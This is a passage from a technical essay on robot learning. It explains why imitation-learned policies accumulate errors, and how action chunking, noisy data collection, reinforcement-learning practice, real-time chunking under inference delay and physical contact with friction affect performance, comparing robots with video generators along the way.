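The square appears because one mistake can take the policy outside the states in the recordings, and in the worst case it then fails at every remaining step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, one at the first step can spoil $T$ steps, one at the second $T-1$, and so on, which adds up to $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$. If they are concentrated at the start, the total can reach the full bound of $T^2\epsilon$, which quadruples when the task doubles in length. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, isolated mistakes would spoil 0.1 steps on average, evenly spread mistakes could spoil about 5, and the full bound allows 10.

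This is an upper limit, and most tasks will stay below it, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach it. Their solution is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert demonstrates the task, and a computer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then runs, and the expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, including those it reached by mistake. The computer adds these states and actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. For a towel, the second round would include dropped corners and twisted hems, each with the movement a person would use to recover.

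For the best policy in the sequence, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate in the states that the policies themselves reach. The number $u$ is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Someone can straighten a crooked fold in a few steps, so $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. But no expert can put a broken glass back on the table. For mistakes like that, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the square returns.

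Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In the Mario test the expert was a planning program, which can label thousands of states without tiring. Labeling is harder for a person, who has to give the right motor commands for an arm while the learned policy is controlling it. Robotics teams therefore often use a variant in which a person watches the robot, takes control when something goes wrong, and then lets the robot resume.

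### Why motor commands are worse than words

Language models also learn by imitation and then run on their own output, yet they can write for pages and stay coherent. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains part of the difference. A language model picks each word from a finite list, so it can often pick exactly the word the expert would have, which introduces no error. Errors over such discrete choices grow at most polynomially with length. Foster and colleagues (2024) showed that a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the effect of length.

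A joint angle is a real number, so a network almost never predicts it exactly. With $n$ perfect samples of a smooth function, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value at a new point, but it has zero chance of matching it exactly. If $\epsilon$ counts every inexact action as a mistake, it equals 1, and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound guarantees nothing.

Simchowitz and colleagues then prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that look favorable. The expert never acts at random, and its actions change smoothly with the state. The physical system is also smooth, and so stable that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially fast, whether the expert controls the system or nobody does. The learner has $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each. It does not know the physical rules, and it cannot try anything out or ask the expert for more recordings.

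The theorem covers what they call simple policies. Such a policy uses only the current state and responds to it smoothly, and if it adds randomness, the randomness does not depend on the state. For these policies there are problems on which a learner can bring the error on the expert's own states down to some small $\epsilon_n$, while the error in execution is at least

$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ c\},$$

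where $C$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$, and $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the recordings. Two numbers describe the state of each, and the relevant demonstrations vary only the second. The expert's action cancels the second number's effect on the first. In one of the systems, that effect would otherwise bring the first number back to zero after an error. An imitator that copies the expert cancels it too, so it must correct errors in the first number some other way, and no recording shows how.

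If that correction has strength $k$, then at one setting of the construction each step multiplies an error in the first number by $1.5+k$ in one system and by $-0.875+k$ in the other. An error shrinks only if its factor lies between $-1$ and 1, and the two factors are always 2.375 apart, so no single $k$ makes the error shrink in both systems. With $k=0$ the error grows by half at every step in the first system. With $k=-1.5$ it vanishes after one step in the first system but more than doubles at every step in the second. The best compromise makes it grow by about 19% per step in both. A towel might pose a similar problem if every demonstrator kept it perfectly straight, because the recordings would not show which way to pull a skewed one.

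When the team simulated their construction, an ordinary imitator's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training, but the imitator got worse at controlling the system. Random commands eventually worked better than every trained policy, because the system settles down by itself. Mathematicians designed these examples as worst cases, and they do not prove that any particular household task behaves this way. They do show that a policy with a small prediction error can still perform badly on a smooth, stable task.

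A policy can escape by breaking any one of the three conditions. Imagine a simplified system in which each step multiplies the error by either $+1.1$ or $-1.1$, and the learner does not know which. It can use the following strategies:

- It alternates between the two possible corrections, one of which is right, so the error is gone within two steps. This takes a sense of time as well as of the current state.
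- It compares the result of its last action with what each sign would have produced, and then uses the correct one.
- It picks a correction at random. Each step then has an even chance of wiping out the error, although a wrong guess more than doubles it.
- It switches abruptly between the corrections depending on the size of the error, which gives up smoothness.

Diffusion policies and policies that act in chunks also fall outside the theorem's simple class, and both did better than plain imitation in the simulations. But if the system is unstable without control, like a pole that someone balances upright, and its state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step however the learner uses the recordings. The remaining option is to change the recordings, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the error even for plain imitation.

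### Looking less often, and nudging the teacher

Robot builders adopted action chunks before this theory existed, partly because a chunk keeps the arm moving while the network computes the next one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate reason to use them, which is accuracy. Within a chunk, the robot runs in open loop, meaning that it acts without looking at the results. In closed loop, it corrects itself using sensor readings.

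Sensing less often can help a robot control its errors. Repeated sensing lets a robot recover from a failed grasp, but feedback only helps if the robot responds correctly. Suppose a system shrinks any error by 10% per step when left alone, and a badly trained policy multiplies the error by 1.5 each time it reacts. If the policy reacts at every step, the error grows by 50% each step. If it reacts once and then lets four more steps run, the error changes by a factor of $1.5\times0.9^4\approx0.98$ per five-step chunk and slowly shrinks. With eight-step chunks, the factor is about 0.72.

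Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system, so short chunks are enough and much longer ones add little. The result also requires the robot to carry out the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts ten actions, performs one and then predicts again.

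They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs a tool on a frame, using policies that differed only in how many actions they predicted. Success depended far more on how many actions the robot performed before looking again than on how many the policy predicted, and performing slightly more actions between looks raised the success rate sharply. *LEAF* (2026) lists settings for four policies, and all four fit this pattern. They predict 10 or 32 actions at a time and perform 5 or 10 of them.

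Robot arms usually meet the stability condition because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper, and a simple, fast controller in the arm steers towards that target and damps disturbances on the way. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lacks such a controller and is unstable without feedback. Chunks made its performance much worse.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. While the expert controls the machine, a program adds random disturbances to the expert's commands before the machine carries them out, but records the commands the expert intended. The disturbances keep pushing the machine slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. A policy trained on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs has an error that grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well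 as DAgger, though it collected data only once and didn't need to run the trained policy to do so. Performance collapsed when the program recorded the disturbed commands rather than the intended ones.

An engineer could apply both methods to the towel. The arm's own controller makes chunks safe, and small random tugs during teleoperation would add examples of skewed towels to the data. But the same tugs could ruin a task that needs very steady movement, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots.

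### Does it matter that the policy is generative?

Many roboticists credit the success of diffusion policies to the method they share with image generators, above all its ability to pick one option instead of averaging when demonstrators disagree. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks.

Earlier studies often compared a modern generative network with an older, smaller one that predicted a single answer. This team used the same network for both methods. To turn a flow-matching policy into an ordinary regression policy, they fixed the noise input at zero and trained the network to output the action in one step. The two performed about equally on most tasks, and the generative version won by more than 5% on only a handful, such as precise insertion. When both started from a large pretrained robot model, flow matching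 averaged 92.5% and regression 90.6% on four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

The team also looked for cases where the policy chose between two equally good movements, which generative models are supposed to handle. In one benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it equally well on the left or the right. From the symmetrical position, all the sampled movements went to the same side. If the policy had been choosing between separate options, averaging its samples would have produced a useless movement in between, but averaging 64 samples only lowered success from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% on the tool-hanging task.

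The likely reason is that the demonstrations are sparse. Camera images and joint positions vary in so many ways that two demonstrators almost never face the same situation and act differently in it. The averaging problem exists in principle, but it rarely occurs in these benchmarks.

That leaves the advantage on precise tasks to explain. Pan and colleagues separate three ingredients of a generative policy: it learns a whole distribution of actions, it receives random noise during training, and it refines its output in several steps with a training signal at each step. They then built a policy that has only the last two. Their minimal iterative policy makes two passes. In the first, the network predicts the action from the observation alone. In the second, it receives the observation and a spoiled action and has to restore the correct one. With $a$ the demonstrated action, $o$ the observation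 and $z$ random noise, training makes the average of

$$\|\pi(o,\,0,\,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\,0.9\,a+0.1\,z,\,0.9)-a\|^2$$

as small as possible. The last number tells the network which pass it is on. When the robot runs, there is no noise, and the second pass simply refines the first guess.

This policy performed as well as flow matching with two passes through the network instead of nine, and averaged 92.7% on the same LIBERO tasks. Policies with only noise or only refinement did no better than regression. Learning the distribution of actions, the part that makes a model generative, contributed the least.

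All three kinds of policy had the same prediction error on held-out demonstrations. On unfamiliar observations, though, regression more often produced movements unlike anything in the demonstrations. The refined policies stayed closer to the set of plausible movements, which is the finding that Hou and colleagues cite. This matters for compounding error because a robot that has just made a mistake faces unfamiliar observations, and a plausible movement gives it a better chance of recovering.

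These results are in some tension with the theorem about simple policies, in which randomness that depends on the state can help avoid the problem. On the benchmarks, switching the randomness off at run time made almost no difference, so the gains of real diffusion policies probably have another source. Simchowitz co-authored all three 2025 studies, so they are less independent than studies by separate teams would be. The benchmarks are also simulated, and most cover one task at a time. The ability to represent several options could matter more in a model trained on hundreds of tasks and many robots.

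### Video generators drift too

A video generator can suffer from compounding error as well. One that makes a film frame by frame may learn from real earlier frames, but when it runs it has to build on frames that it made itself. Ross and colleagues cite an example from 2006, by Kääriäinen, of a program that predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous output and has an error rate of $\epsilon$. When it runs on its own outputs for $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is

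$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

For an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, this gives 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. The example involves no robot, cloth or friction. The equivalent in a generated video is a white towel that slowly turns cream, or a hand that gains an extra finger and keeps it.

Generating a whole clip at once avoids much of this, because the last frame is not built from a finished first frame that already contains errors. Errors still occur, but they do not necessarily grow over the course of the clip. When a film is too long for the computer to process in one go, the generator has to continue from the last frames it made, and drift can return at every join.

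A robot policy does much the same thing within a chunk, refining all the actions together. It usually cannot do this for a whole task, because the right movement for the second half depends on where the cloth has landed. A factory robot that repeats one weld can plan everything in advance, but only because engineers make sure the car frame is always in the same place.

Drift also does less harm in a generated film because the generator paints the target as well as the motion. If a generated hand reaching for a cup wanders 3 cm to the left, the generator can paint the cup 3 cm further left too, and the viewer sees a hand pick up a cup. For a robot, in Jang's comparison, someone else paints the cup, so it stays where it was. A robot's hand that drifts by 3 cm misses the cup or knocks it over, and the next chunk of actions has to start from there.

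Pan and colleagues explain the same difference by what each task aims for. Someone generating images or text wants good and varied samples, and many outputs qualify. Control needs only one action, but that action must lead to a good result. A film can drift and still be acceptable, but a robot hand reaching for a cup has to stay within the small set of positions that work for that cup.

A film loses this freedom when it has to match something outside itself. An advertisement has to show the actual product, and an actor's face has to stay the same for two hours. Long generated films are difficult because viewers notice when the face changes, though the maker can still redo a bad minute from the last good frame.

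### Practice and correction

The exponential bounds apply to policies that learn only from recordings of an expert. A robot that practises also records the states its own mistakes lead to, which the expert's demonstrations leave out. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually favours actions that led to better scores.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does this with a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a policy built on a model that first trained on images and text. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person who takes over when it goes wrong, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Comparing its estimates before and after a stretch of movement shows whether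 the movement helped. If the estimate is 100 steps and the robot acts for 10, the new estimate should be 90. If the new estimate is 80, the robot has saved 10 steps. If the robot has dropped the towel and the new estimate is 130, the robot has lost 40.

The training program labels each action positive or negative according to this comparison, and always labels human corrections positive. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. During operation, the robot runs with the label set to positive. The bad attempts are useful because they show the network which actions go with the negative label.

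On folding T-shirts and shorts, one round of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the success rate above 90%. A second round mainly made the robot faster, and the two rounds together increased successful folds per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. Output fell after the first round and then doubled, and the robot reached about 90% success on both folding and labelling the box. On making espresso and folding a mixed pile of laundry, practice cut the failure rate roughly in half and more than doubled output. Mixed laundry, measured on button-up shirts, was the only task where the success rate stayed below about 90%.

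The clearest test of fixing a specific mistake used a single orange T-shirt, laid out so that the policy trained on demonstrations often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time.

Two studies from September 2026 report average success on real robots before and after training with feedback. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), other AI models chose what the robot should practise and judged whether it had succeeded. Human judges found that average success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. In one six-hour session, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to reset the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the feedback came from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Average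 success on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gain was largest on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%, and smallest on one with a toy duck, where the policy had already reached 95%.

These improvements are large, and they took hours or days of practice rather than thousands of hours of new demonstrations. But the policies were weak to begin with. A robot that succeeds 72% of the time still fails more than one in four attempts, and it isn't clear that practice on one task carries over to the next. The theory implies that early gains should be large, because a few hundred attempts cover the most common mistakes and the rest are rare.

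Amin and colleagues note that human corrections interrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even among expert operators, and do little to make the robot faster. They use corrections for large mistakes and leave the fine details to practice. Humanoids are harder for a person to take over smoothly because they have many joints and fingers. *ROVE* (2026) reports that the resulting corrections are often hesitant or wrong, so a policy that copies them also learns to hesitate. Such corrections violate DAgger's assumption that the expert always gives the right answer.

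Recent methods therefore treat a correction as evidence rather than simply copying it. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a given action, and how consistently, in each direction of movement. The policy must stay close to the corrections where people agree but is free to do better where they don't. With the same amount of practice data, *BEE* averaged 91.2% on three real tasks and a simulated one, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. These figures compare the finished systems, not how much each one improved. *UniIntervene* (2026) aims to reduce human effort. On five tasks with a real arm, it needed 57% fewer interventions than an established method and had an average success rate 8.6% higher, though the success rates come from only 20 trials per task.

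Physical Intelligence has since focused practice on the parts of a task where small errors matter most. Its paper *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) explains that picking up a screwdriver may be easy, but lining it up with a tiny screw is much harder, and the company applies reinforcement learning to such precise phases. With the towel, likewise, a policy can drift by a centimetre while crossing the table and correct itself later, but it needs to be accurate when the fingers close on the hem.

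Most robots do not yet learn by practising. Levine wrote in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations. Practice requires a robot, a scene that a person or machine can reset, and a way to judge success. The robot will also make mistakes, such as spilling coffee while it practises pouring.

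## Time: a late frame and a late movement

The calculations of compounding error assumed that every correction was immediate. A real robot needs time to take a camera picture, run the policy and send commands to the motors, and a towel sliding off the table keeps sliding in the meantime. A video generator usually needs far more time, but the action in its clip doesn't advance while the computer works.

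### Rate, delay and reaction time

The control rate is the number of commands the motors receive each second. Many robot arms run at 50 commands a second (50 Hz), which leaves 20 milliseconds (ms) between commands. Inference means running a trained neural network, and the inference delay is the time between taking an observation and having the resulting commands ready. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes the time for sending data over a computer network in this delay.

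Suppose a robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres per second and the policy's information is 200 ms old. The hand is then

$$0.5\ \text{m/s}\times 0.2\ \text{s}=0.1\ \text{m},$$

or 10 cm, from the position the policy is working with. A program can correct much of this, because it knows which commands it sent the arm in the meantime. It has no such record for a rolling cup or a person's hand.

Reaction time runs from an event to the first movement that takes the event into account. It can be longer than the inference delay because the event may happen just after the camera has taken its picture. *VLASH* (2025) calculates the worst case from the inference delay $L$ and the time $D$ the robot spends carrying out a chunk of actions. A robot that stops moving to compute has to finish the current computation, carry out that whole chunk and compute again, which takes $D+2L$. A robot that computes continuously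 while it moves takes $2L$. With a delay of 100 ms and chunks of half a second, the worst cases are 700 ms and 200 ms. Events happen at random moments, so *FASTER* (2026) treats reaction time as a random variable. In this example the averages are 400 ms and 150 ms.

Throughput, the amount of output per second, is separate from latency. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed robot policies on the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's onboard computer for robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took a median of 405 ms to produce 50 actions, or 8.1 ms per action. A 50 Hz arm uses one action every 20 ms, so π0.5 produces actions more than twice as fast as the arm uses them, but even the first action is based on a picture that is 405 ms old. A second computer working in parallel could double the throughput, but the pictures would be just as old.

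When someone generates a picture, a delay only makes them wait. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes how users who wait minutes for a generated video become cautious, because each bad idea wastes that time. They can still edit the result before anyone else sees it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) contrasts slow text generation, which annoys the user, with a slow robot, which might spill hot coffee in the user's lap.

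### A slow model above a fast one

The simplest way to cope with the delay is for the robot to carry out a chunk, hold still while the computer works, and then carry out the next. This is good enough for a towel lying on a table, and many robot policies ran this way. But the pauses add up, and they make the motion differ from the demonstrations, since the people who recorded those did not stop every half second. A robot that has to balance or catch something often cannot stop at all.

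Another solution is to split the policy into two networks. In Helix, the system that folds laundry on Figure's humanoid, a large vision-language model interprets the scene and instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network uses its latest output, new camera images and joint readings to issue commands at 200 Hz. At 0.5 metres per second, a hand travels about 6 cm between two updates of the large model and 2.5 mm between two commands. The split works because information such as "this is a towel, fold the near edge over" stays true for seconds, whereas the position of a fingertip changes almost immediately.

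The motor controllers that damp disturbances in the arm run below both networks, commonly at around 1,000 Hz, but they have no information about the cloth.

*ZimaBlue* (2026) applies the same division to a policy that also predicts video, which takes a lot of computation for a controller. Its slow network has 5 billion parameters and its fast one 0.5 billion, and the fast network reuses intermediate results from the slow one. This division, fewer refinement steps and faster code together cut the control loop from 450 ms to 33 ms on a desktop graphics card. Black and colleagues point out that such designs have drawbacks, because the fast network has to stay small and the pair needs its own training recipe.

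### Joining one chunk to the next

A robot with a single large model can also keep moving by starting to compute its next chunk of actions before the current one runs out. But the old chunk may move the hand over an obstacle while the new one moves it underneath. Switching suddenly between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can send the hand into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk holds 50 actions, or one second of motion. The procedure is:

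1. After 25 actions, the computer takes the latest observation and starts on a new chunk.
2. It estimates from recent experience how long the computation will take, say six steps. The robot will spend those steps on the old chunk's next six actions.
3. The program therefore holds the first six actions of the new chunk to those values, and the network generates the rest to fit them.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first six actions, which it has already performed, and goes on from the seventh.

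Image editors do the same thing when they fill a hole in a photograph so that the edges match, and the technique has the same name in both fields, inpainting. But a match over six actions often proved too weak to stop the new chunk from changing direction. Real-time chunking therefore also pulls later actions towards the old plan, with a weight that shrinks the further ahead they lie. Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number the robot performs between the starts of two computations, and $d$ the delay in steps. Counting from zero, action $i$ has the weight

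$$W_i=c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1},\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1},\qquad d\le i<H-s.$$

With $H=50$, $s=25$ and $d=6$, the weight is 1 for actions before action 6, 0.88 for action 6, 0.19 for action 15, 0.001 for action 24 and 0 for the actions after that. New observations therefore have more influence over actions later in the plan.

The pull takes computing time, because at every refinement step the program has to trace how a change in the noisy chunk would affect the finished one. It raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms in Black and colleagues' tests, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) found that inference took 1.79 times as long. A later version moves the work into training, where the network learns to continue from actions that are already fixed. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) reports that this adds no inference time and matches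 the original's performance on real robots, but engineers have to guess in advance which delays the robot will meet.

### Success at different delays

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 trials, some with 100 or 200 ms of added delay. Real-time chunking completed as much work per minute at the longest delay, more than 300 ms, as at the shortest. The stop-and-wait robot slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so violently under the added delay that its safety stop cut in.

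Those failures are compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that averaging a policy's samples does little harm. Pan and colleagues averaged movements that the policy proposed for the same observation, whereas here the chunks came from different moments and some of the averaged plan was already out of date.

Most objects in these six tasks stay put until the robot touches them, so a late picture of a shirt is still roughly right. Moving objects are a harder test. With *VLASH*, a robot played table tennis against a person and hit 55% of single returns, while the stop-and-wait version largely failed.

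Delay also worsens results in simulation. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four methods using the same code. On fast physics puzzles with a delay of eight steps, plain switching from chunk to chunk solved fewer than 40%. A2C2, a method in which a small extra network corrects every action using the latest observation, still solved over 90%. Agouzoul then ran a small robot policy on the LIBERO benchmark, where a simulated arm moves household objects. Each action lasts 50 ms, so the longest delay, 20 steps, is one second.

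| Method | How it copes with delay | Success, no delay | Success, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | uses each new chunk as soon as it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | fits the new chunk to the old one | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time version | learns to continue a fixed start | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| *VLASH*, trained for delays up to 16 steps | supplies the arm's future position | 57–61% | 56% |
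| A2C2 | corrects each action with a fresh observation | 70% | 58% |

The *VLASH* score is an upper bound, because the test supplied the arm's true future position from the recordings. Even so, methods that only smooth the join between chunks lose most of their success at long delays, while methods that update the information keep most of theirs. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) explains that lining up two chunks in time does not correct for changes in the robot's state during the computation. *FutureRTC* (2026) therefore adds a network that predicts what the robot will observe by the time it acts. *JEPA-Tuner* (November 2026) still found that real-time chunking and its trained successors lost a lot of performance at high delay.

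These drops are hard to reconcile fully with the real robot's steady output. The real tests stopped at about 300 ms, used a stronger policy and let the robot retry most tasks until time ran out. The simulated robot also finished all 50 actions in each chunk before starting the next, so it had little chance to recover from mistakes. For still objects and delays of a few hundred milliseconds, the real-robot evidence deserves more weight. Under those conditions, delay mostly slows a robot down and explains little of the trouble robots have with a towel.

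### The computer a robot can carry

A video company can run its generator on as many data-centre chips as it needs, but a robot has to carry a computer powered by the battery that drives its motors, or rely on a connection to a computer elsewhere. Agouzoul lists time estimates by Jiang and colleagues for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The last column shows how far a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels in that time.

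| Where the model runs | Estimated delay | Hand movement |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 4 mm |
| Desktop graphics card, wired | 31.1 ms | 1.6 cm |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2.6 cm |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3.7 cm |
| Distant data centre, over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13.7 cm |

These estimates are too optimistic. Black and colleagues report that π0 takes 46 ms to process its inputs on a desktop card of the same type, before it refines any actions. *VLA-HWBench* measured 405 ms for π0.5 on the Thor, almost eight times the estimate for its predecessor. The hand would move 20 cm in that time. Smaller policies are faster. On the same computer, X-VLA took 77 ms and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 took 119 ms.

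The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a powerful nearby server, reached over Wi-Fi, could answer up to three times as fast as the robot's own computer. It also cites a finding that running the model on the robot can shorten its operating time by up to 45%, so a four-hour battery could last little more than two hours.

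Remote computing suits a factory that controls its own network and can share one server among many robots. A home network is less predictable. Over the slow cloud connection in the table, the chip needs 3.2 ms and the network adds 270 ms. If the connection drops, a robot working in one-second chunks has at most a second of planned movement left. Some systems therefore split the work. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) runs the neural networks on a server but keeps the control loop on the robot, and communication between them takes 10 to 15 ms.

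### Worlds that answer in real time

Interactive video models are a serious objection to the claim that robots must respond in real time and image generators need not. A user presses a key or types an instruction, and the model generates what happens next while the user watches. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 did this in 2025 at 24 frames per second, and NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes worlds that stayed consistent for minutes. Genie 4 followed in October 2026 with sound and live changes to the scene. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives its limit as about a minute of continuous interaction, while 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites a report of two minutes. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a model that runs at 24 frames per second with no preset session length.

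A high frame rate does not guarantee a quick response. *ABot-World-0* (2026) streams 16 frames per second but takes 1.2 seconds to show the effect of an action. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent systems with delays from about half a second to ten seconds. The paper's own system generates 83 frames per second on one desktop graphics card and shows the effect of a key press after 112 ms, or roughly nine frames. One software improvement raised the frame rate by only 14% but cut the delay from 367 ms to 121 ms. The system also uses an ordinary game engine to keep track of the world and its rules, so the video model only does the drawing.

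These models generate video in chunks, so new information can arrive halfway through a computation, as it does for a robot. In *Swerve, Don't Wait*, Duan, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the first refinement step largely settles how a chunk responds to the user's action. The last step takes in only 2–17% as much of that action as the first, so switching to a new action in the later steps changes very little. Their method recomputes the first step with the new action and keeps half of the refinement already done. For one model, this cut the response delay from 1,125 ms to 417 ms, assuming that generation keeps pace with playback.

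So the objection holds for computing speed alone. The fastest interactive video responds sooner than π0.5 does on a robot's own computer, although the video needs a desktop graphics card that draws several times as much power.

The remaining difference is that generated video can wait for the model, while the physical world keeps moving as a robot's model computes. When a chunk of video is late, the player sees the last frame for a little longer, and a falling cup hangs in the air. The server in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) holds a few finished frames in a queue to even out their arrival, and pauses the model when the queue is full. A real cup that slides off a 75 cm table reaches the floor in about 390 ms. On the Thor, π0.5 would still need another 15 ms to finish its first computation.

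## Contact: friction, touch and what a camera cannot see

Whether a cup slides off a table depends on friction, which a camera doesn't measure. Reaching for the cup is mostly a matter of geometry, which cameras show well. Once the fingers touch it, the outcome also depends on how heavy the cup is, how much its surface gives and how slippery it is.

### How force changes when surfaces meet

Suppose a robot finger closes on a drinking glass. Let $x$ be how far the commanded position lies past the surface of the glass, so that $x$ is negative while the finger is still on its way. Fingers, arms and glasses all bend slightly, so the force on the glass behaves roughly like that of a spring with stiffness $k$:

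$$F=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<0,\\ kx & \text{if } x\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

A fairly stiff robot hand might have a stiffness of $k=5{,}000$ newtons per metre. A finger that stops 1 mm short of an object exerts no force, while one that aims 1 mm past the surface presses with 5 newtons (N), about the weight of half a litre of water. Photographs of the two would look almost the same. With a rubber fingertip a tenth as stiff, the same 1 mm error produces only about 0.5 N, so soft fingertips are a cheap way to make a robot less sensitive to position errors.

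The grip also has to stop the glass from sliding. Two surfaces hold together as long as

$$|F_t|\le\mu F_n,$$

where $F_n$ is the force pressing them together, $F_t$ is the sideways force along the surface, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on both materials and on anything between them. A 0.3 kg glass weighs $0.3\times 9.81=2.94$ N. Two fingers gripping it from opposite sides carry 1.47 N each, so each must press with at least

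$$\frac{1.47}{0.6}\approx 2.5\ \text{N}\quad\text{if }\mu=0.6,\qquad \frac{1.47}{0.3}=4.9\ \text{N}\quad\text{if }\mu=0.3.$$

A dry glass might have the higher value of $\mu$, and the same glass the lower one when wet. If the fingers press with 3 N each, the dry glass stays put. On the wet glass they supply only 1.8 N of friction against 2.94 N of weight, so it accelerates downwards at 3.8 metres per second squared and slides about 2 cm in the first tenth of a second. The two glasses can look identical, and an image generator can draw the same hand around both.

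A robot that always squeezes hard can hold a sturdy glass but will crush a paper cup. To slide only the top towel off a stack, its finger needs more friction with that towel than the towel has with the one below, and a photograph doesn't show how much friction there is in either place.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Friction and mass usually change little during a task, but they don't appear in an image. Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, tested how this affects a robot by having it pick up a can that always looked the same but was empty in half the trials and full of marbles in the other half. Policies with only cameras tended to use an average grip, while policies that also had touch sensors learned one grip for the light can and another for the heavy one.

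The can experiment is an exception to Pan and colleagues' finding that demonstrators almost never act differently in the same situation. People gripped the two cans differently for good reason, but the two situations looked the same on camera. A generative policy could pick one of the two grips instead of averaging them, but its choice would be a guess.

Noisy sensing is a separate problem, because it affects things a camera can see, such as where the rim of the glass is. The camera's estimate may be a few millimetres off, or the robot's own fingers may block the view. Another camera or a better one helps. Taking more readings helps less than one might hope, because real sensor errors are often not independent from one moment to the next and vary with lighting, movement and the surface (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

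Some outcomes also depend on differences too small for any practical sensor to detect. When a robot lowers a rod into a tight hole and the rod touches the rim, a tenth of a millimetre can determine whether it drops in or jams. Better measurement then helps little, and it makes more sense to slide the rod around until it falls in, or to try again. In Goldberg's example, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop the glass of water it is carrying.

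### Why simulators cope better with walking than with grasping

A physics simulator calculates how bodies move, so engineers can train a policy in it without wearing out a robot. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when that policy runs on a real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this performance gap from the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ are the average scores of a policy $\pi$ in the two worlds, the performance gap is

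$$G(\pi)=|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

A simulator never matches reality exactly, but a policy trained in one can perform almost as well on a real robot if its success doesn't depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

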